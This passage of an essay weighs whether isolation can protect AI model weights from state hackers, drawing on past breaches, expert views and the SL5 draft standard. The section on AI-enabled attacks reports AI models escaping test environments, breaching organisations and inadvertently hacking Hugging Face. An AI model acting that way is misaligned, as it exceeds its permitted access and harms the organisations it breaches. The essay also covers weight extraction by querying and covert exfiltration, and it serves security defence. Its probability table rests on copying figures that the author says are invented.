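With five such employees, the chance falls to about 10%. Isolation can therefore reduce this risk too, but only if it cuts the number of people who can read the files.

### Objections and replies

Companies have lost closely guarded keys. Intruders took or used keys in at least five of nine cases. Microsoft's signing key was supposed to stay in an environment much like the ones AI developers are building.

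However, in two of the five, at DigiNotar and Bybit, the attackers got keys to sign things for them but did not obtain the keys themselves. The equivalent for a model is sending it questions, which does not normally hand over the weights. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, also sees keys as a hopeful example, pointing out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that certificate authorities routinely protect keys that would be worth billions to a thief. DigiNotar's breach is mixed evidence, because the intruder used its active keys but apparently could not use the one whose smartcard was in a vault. A model's weights are more like the active keys while the model is answering questions.

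Assets may also leave isolation through routine work, as passwords did when Microsoft's staff and customers emailed them. Weights could too, because training produces intermediate copies, researchers make smaller versions for experiments, and engineers move files between data centres. Their size is a fairly good safeguard, because nobody would email a terabyte by accident, and a stray copy takes up enough storage that a developer who looks for it should find it. Size protects the smaller versions less, and they may keep much of a model's ability.

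The successes reported at Cloudflare and TeamViewer may also be due in large part to the intruders' quick removal, and other reported successes may have been failures that went undetected. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022, thinks that victims never detect most state attacks. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he bases this on leaked NSA records, which list many targets that never appeared in public reports.

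If some failures are hidden, isolation fails more often than the record suggests, but it could still slow intruders down. The intruders at Google took less than two days to steal source code that staff computers could reach, while those at DigiNotar needed two weeks to get from the office network to the certificate servers. A delay like that gives defenders more time to detect an intrusion if they are monitoring the network.

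A defender of isolation might add that most of the failures happened where there were exceptions to it: DigiNotar's permissive firewall rules, the credentials Cloudflare forgot, and the developer at Safe who could change live files without review. On this view, the cases are a reason to do isolation properly.

In practice, isolation always has exceptions, and state hackers look for them. *NSA Top Hacker* (Hackett, 2016) quotes Joyce attributing his unit's success to "knowing that network better than the people who set it up". Joyce also warned companies not to assume that any crack was too small to exploit. eWeek reports his remark that people would be surprised by the difference between what they think is running on their networks and what actually is. Schneier reports from the same talk that such groups keep trying until a defence is temporarily down. Even a network with no outside connection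 needs updates and data, which staff usually carry in on USB sticks, and Nevo notes that malware has crossed that way many times.

So the realistic way to compare systems is by how many exceptions to isolation they have. That number seems to depend mostly on how many people and programs need the asset, which is why DigiNotar could lock away only a key it did not need at the time.

### What weights most resemble

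Weights have something in common with each type of asset in the record:

| | Keys | Source code | Live services | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker wants | One copy | A copy, even a partial one | Control of the running system | One nearly complete copy |
| Who works with it | A few administrators and programs | Most programmers, every day | A few administrators | Many researchers, mostly through other programs |
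| Where it is | A few systems | Repositories and laptops | Many servers | Many servers, some owned by other companies |
| Typical size | A few kilobytes at most | Gigabytes | Not relevant | Terabytes |
| Cases in which intruders reached or used it | At least 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | At least 4 of 11 | None documented |

The comparison with source code fits a developer's research methods better than its weights. A later report by RAND explains that a developer can gather its weights in one place and secure them, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Thiergart says a research secret can be a couple of lines of code. A limit on outbound data is useless against something that small, so a state could learn how to train a similar model even if the weights never left.

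For the weights themselves, the forecast depends on which comparison one chooses and on where the weights are. Suppose a developer keeps an unreleased model on a research cluster, where 300 researchers run experiments on it, and an older model on a service that answers customers' questions. In both places, a hacker has to do two things:

chance of theft = chance of reaching the weights × chance of copying them before discovery

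The past breaches give a rough figure for how often intruders reach an asset, but not for how often they finish copying weights. We therefore assume that one in four intruders at the cluster has time to finish copying, and three in four at the service, because the service needs a looser limit on outbound data.

| If weights are like | Reached in past cases | Chance of theft, research cluster | Chance of theft, customer service |
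|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | 78% | 19% | 58% |
| Keys | 56% | 14% | 42% |
| Live services | 36% | 9% | 27% |

The copying figures are invented and the past cases are a skewed sample, so these are not real estimates. They do show how little the breach record alone can tell us about the risk to weights. With these numbers, treating weights as source code gives about twice the risk of treating them as a live service, and how fast the weights can be copied out matters even more.

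Source code is the natural comparison for the cluster. Hundreds of researchers need to run new programs on the weights every day, and an intruder who controls one researcher's computer can submit programs too. But intruders who reached a source repository could usually download it, whereas a well-designed cluster returns only results. So the 78% is probably too high for the cluster, unless researchers can also read the weight files.

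Live services are the closer match for the customer-facing service, since few employees need access to the machines. But the customer-facing service has to accept input from strangers, and Nevo says there is currently no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. Cryptographers have had decades to check that a key can be used to sign 100 million times without being exposed, and nobody has comparable experience with models. Researchers have already recovered one layer of an OpenAI model just by querying it, though that is far from the whole model.

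Outside hosting adds further risk. According to *CloakLM* (2026), training takes place on tightly controlled machines, but when a service runs on another company's hardware, anyone with access to the same equipment may be able to read the weights from memory.

Developers could further restrict how much data can leave through the service. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress the answers and set a lower cap on outgoing data. It also suggests letting the strongest model send only a few bits at a time to a weaker one, which would write the full answer.

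The longer a developer takes to find intruders, the tighter the limit has to be. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a defence meant to stretch a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. Days would not be enough by the standard of past breaches, since intruders at DigiNotar, Safe, Microsoft and SolarWinds went unnoticed for weeks or longer.

### Attackers and defenders with AI

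All but one of the 16 intrusions began before 2026, and future attackers will have much better tools. On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months.

The letter gives a warning but no measurements. Many of the signatories sell AI models or security products, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) notes that they made no commitments and set no deadlines. But events that year support the letter's general point. In July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that models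 had escaped test environments and breached several organisations. In September, the Hacktron researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI.

None of these was a state attack, and there seems to be no public measurement of how much AI helps a state group get past an isolated environment. AI would most likely help by saving labour. Joyce's unit succeeded by studying networks patiently, and models can now do much of that work. Ladish thinks the leading states can already compromise almost any target but have to choose carefully because attacks are expensive. Nevo points out that in the SolarWinds campaign, people controlled every follow-up intrusion by hand. With AI agents, the group might have followed up on many more of the 18,000 customers that downloaded its back door. Barriers that held because an intruder was busy elsewhere, or paused for several days as at Cloudflare, may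 not hold against a group with thousands of agents.

Defenders have access to the same models, and the letter's signatories believe there is a "defenders' window". The weaknesses they list include excessive permissions, misconfigurations and weak authentication, which resemble those that let intruders into Microsoft's test account and Cloudflare's staff tools. A company can give a model a full list of accounts and login records to search, while an intruder has to explore without being noticed. A model that checked Cloudflare's credentials against such records could probably have caught the four that staff missed. The company would still have to fix the weaknesses, which is slow in a large network.

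Some defences don't depend on whether the attacker or the defender has the better model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. A skilled attacker could still look for an exit that the limit doesn't cover, but a physical limit should last better than the logins and firewall rules that provided most of the protection in past cases. Those cases probably help predict where future intruders will look for weaknesses, but they are a poor guide to how long such barriers will hold.

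### Whether a determined state can be stopped

None of the 16 intrusions is known to have had the thousand people and billion dollars that RAND assumes for a top-priority operation. Expert opinion is therefore better evidence than these cases on whether isolation would hold against such an operation, and the experts disagree.

Brundage thinks developers can make weights very hard to steal. He argues that almost nobody needs to read them directly, so a developer can restrict what passes through the data centre's cables and require several people to approve any transfer. He has yet to see an argument that this is impossible. Ladish also calls the problem solvable, since it needs no new fundamental science, but in 2024 he thought companies were not on track to solve it.

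Others are more doubtful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. The Cipher Brief reports that some experts think commercial products cannot currently defend any internet-connected system against states. Joyce said in 2016 that on any large network "persistence and focus will get you in", even without exploiting unknown software flaws. Nevo says that disconnecting a network helps a lot but does not make it impenetrable. His best-known example is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. It used at least four previously unknown flaws and could spread on USB sticks.

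These views conflict less than they seem. Joyce was talking about large networks, and the most ambitious design for protecting weights is meant to be small. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the weights in "enclaves" with as little software as possible, inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code could run there, and hardware would cap the outgoing data. They thank Joyce for contributing, along with OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, although this does not imply that any of the three agrees with the draft.

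Stuxnet is also an imperfect comparison, because its attackers only had to get a program in, whereas someone stealing model weights would have to get terabytes out as well.

The main disagreement is over models that serve the public. Brundage thinks good interfaces can protect them, while Nevo sees no reliable method yet. The draft standard avoids the question by barring publicly accessible systems from the protected network. It also warns that the cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must leave, which is hard to achieve for a service with many customers.

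### What isolation costs in research speed

Estimates of the cost are mostly guesses. Ladish estimates that protecting against the most determined states would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the strict division of information common in secret government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI developers. Nevo expects less disruption, because the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly on the most advanced models.

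Under the draft standard, each enclave has to fit in one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. For any transfer above the cap, staff would have to carry the data on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these rules may make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that separate sites could exchange updates by disk once a day.

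Researchers would notice the rule on signed code most. If testing and signing take an hour, someone who tries ten small changes one after another would wait more than a working day in total. Staff would soon ask for a faster route for harmless changes, and intruders look for that kind of exception.

Competition makes these delays more harmful. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival. If isolation slows a developer's research by a quarter, the developer loses a three-month lead in a year to a rival that keeps its old pace. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic now argues that some of its older security commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Staff may also leave. The policy researcher Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would leave for a startup.

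Developers can do some of the work before they need it. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* recommends projects that barely affect programmers, such as laying extra network cables for later use or recording which websites consenting employees rely on. Thiergart's task force similarly wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to the highest level within six months of deciding to.

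The task force mainly has in mind a developer whose models can almost do AI research on their own. That developer would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so disconnecting the model from customers would cost less than it does now. A theft would also do the most damage at that point, and six months could be a long time to wait for the protection.
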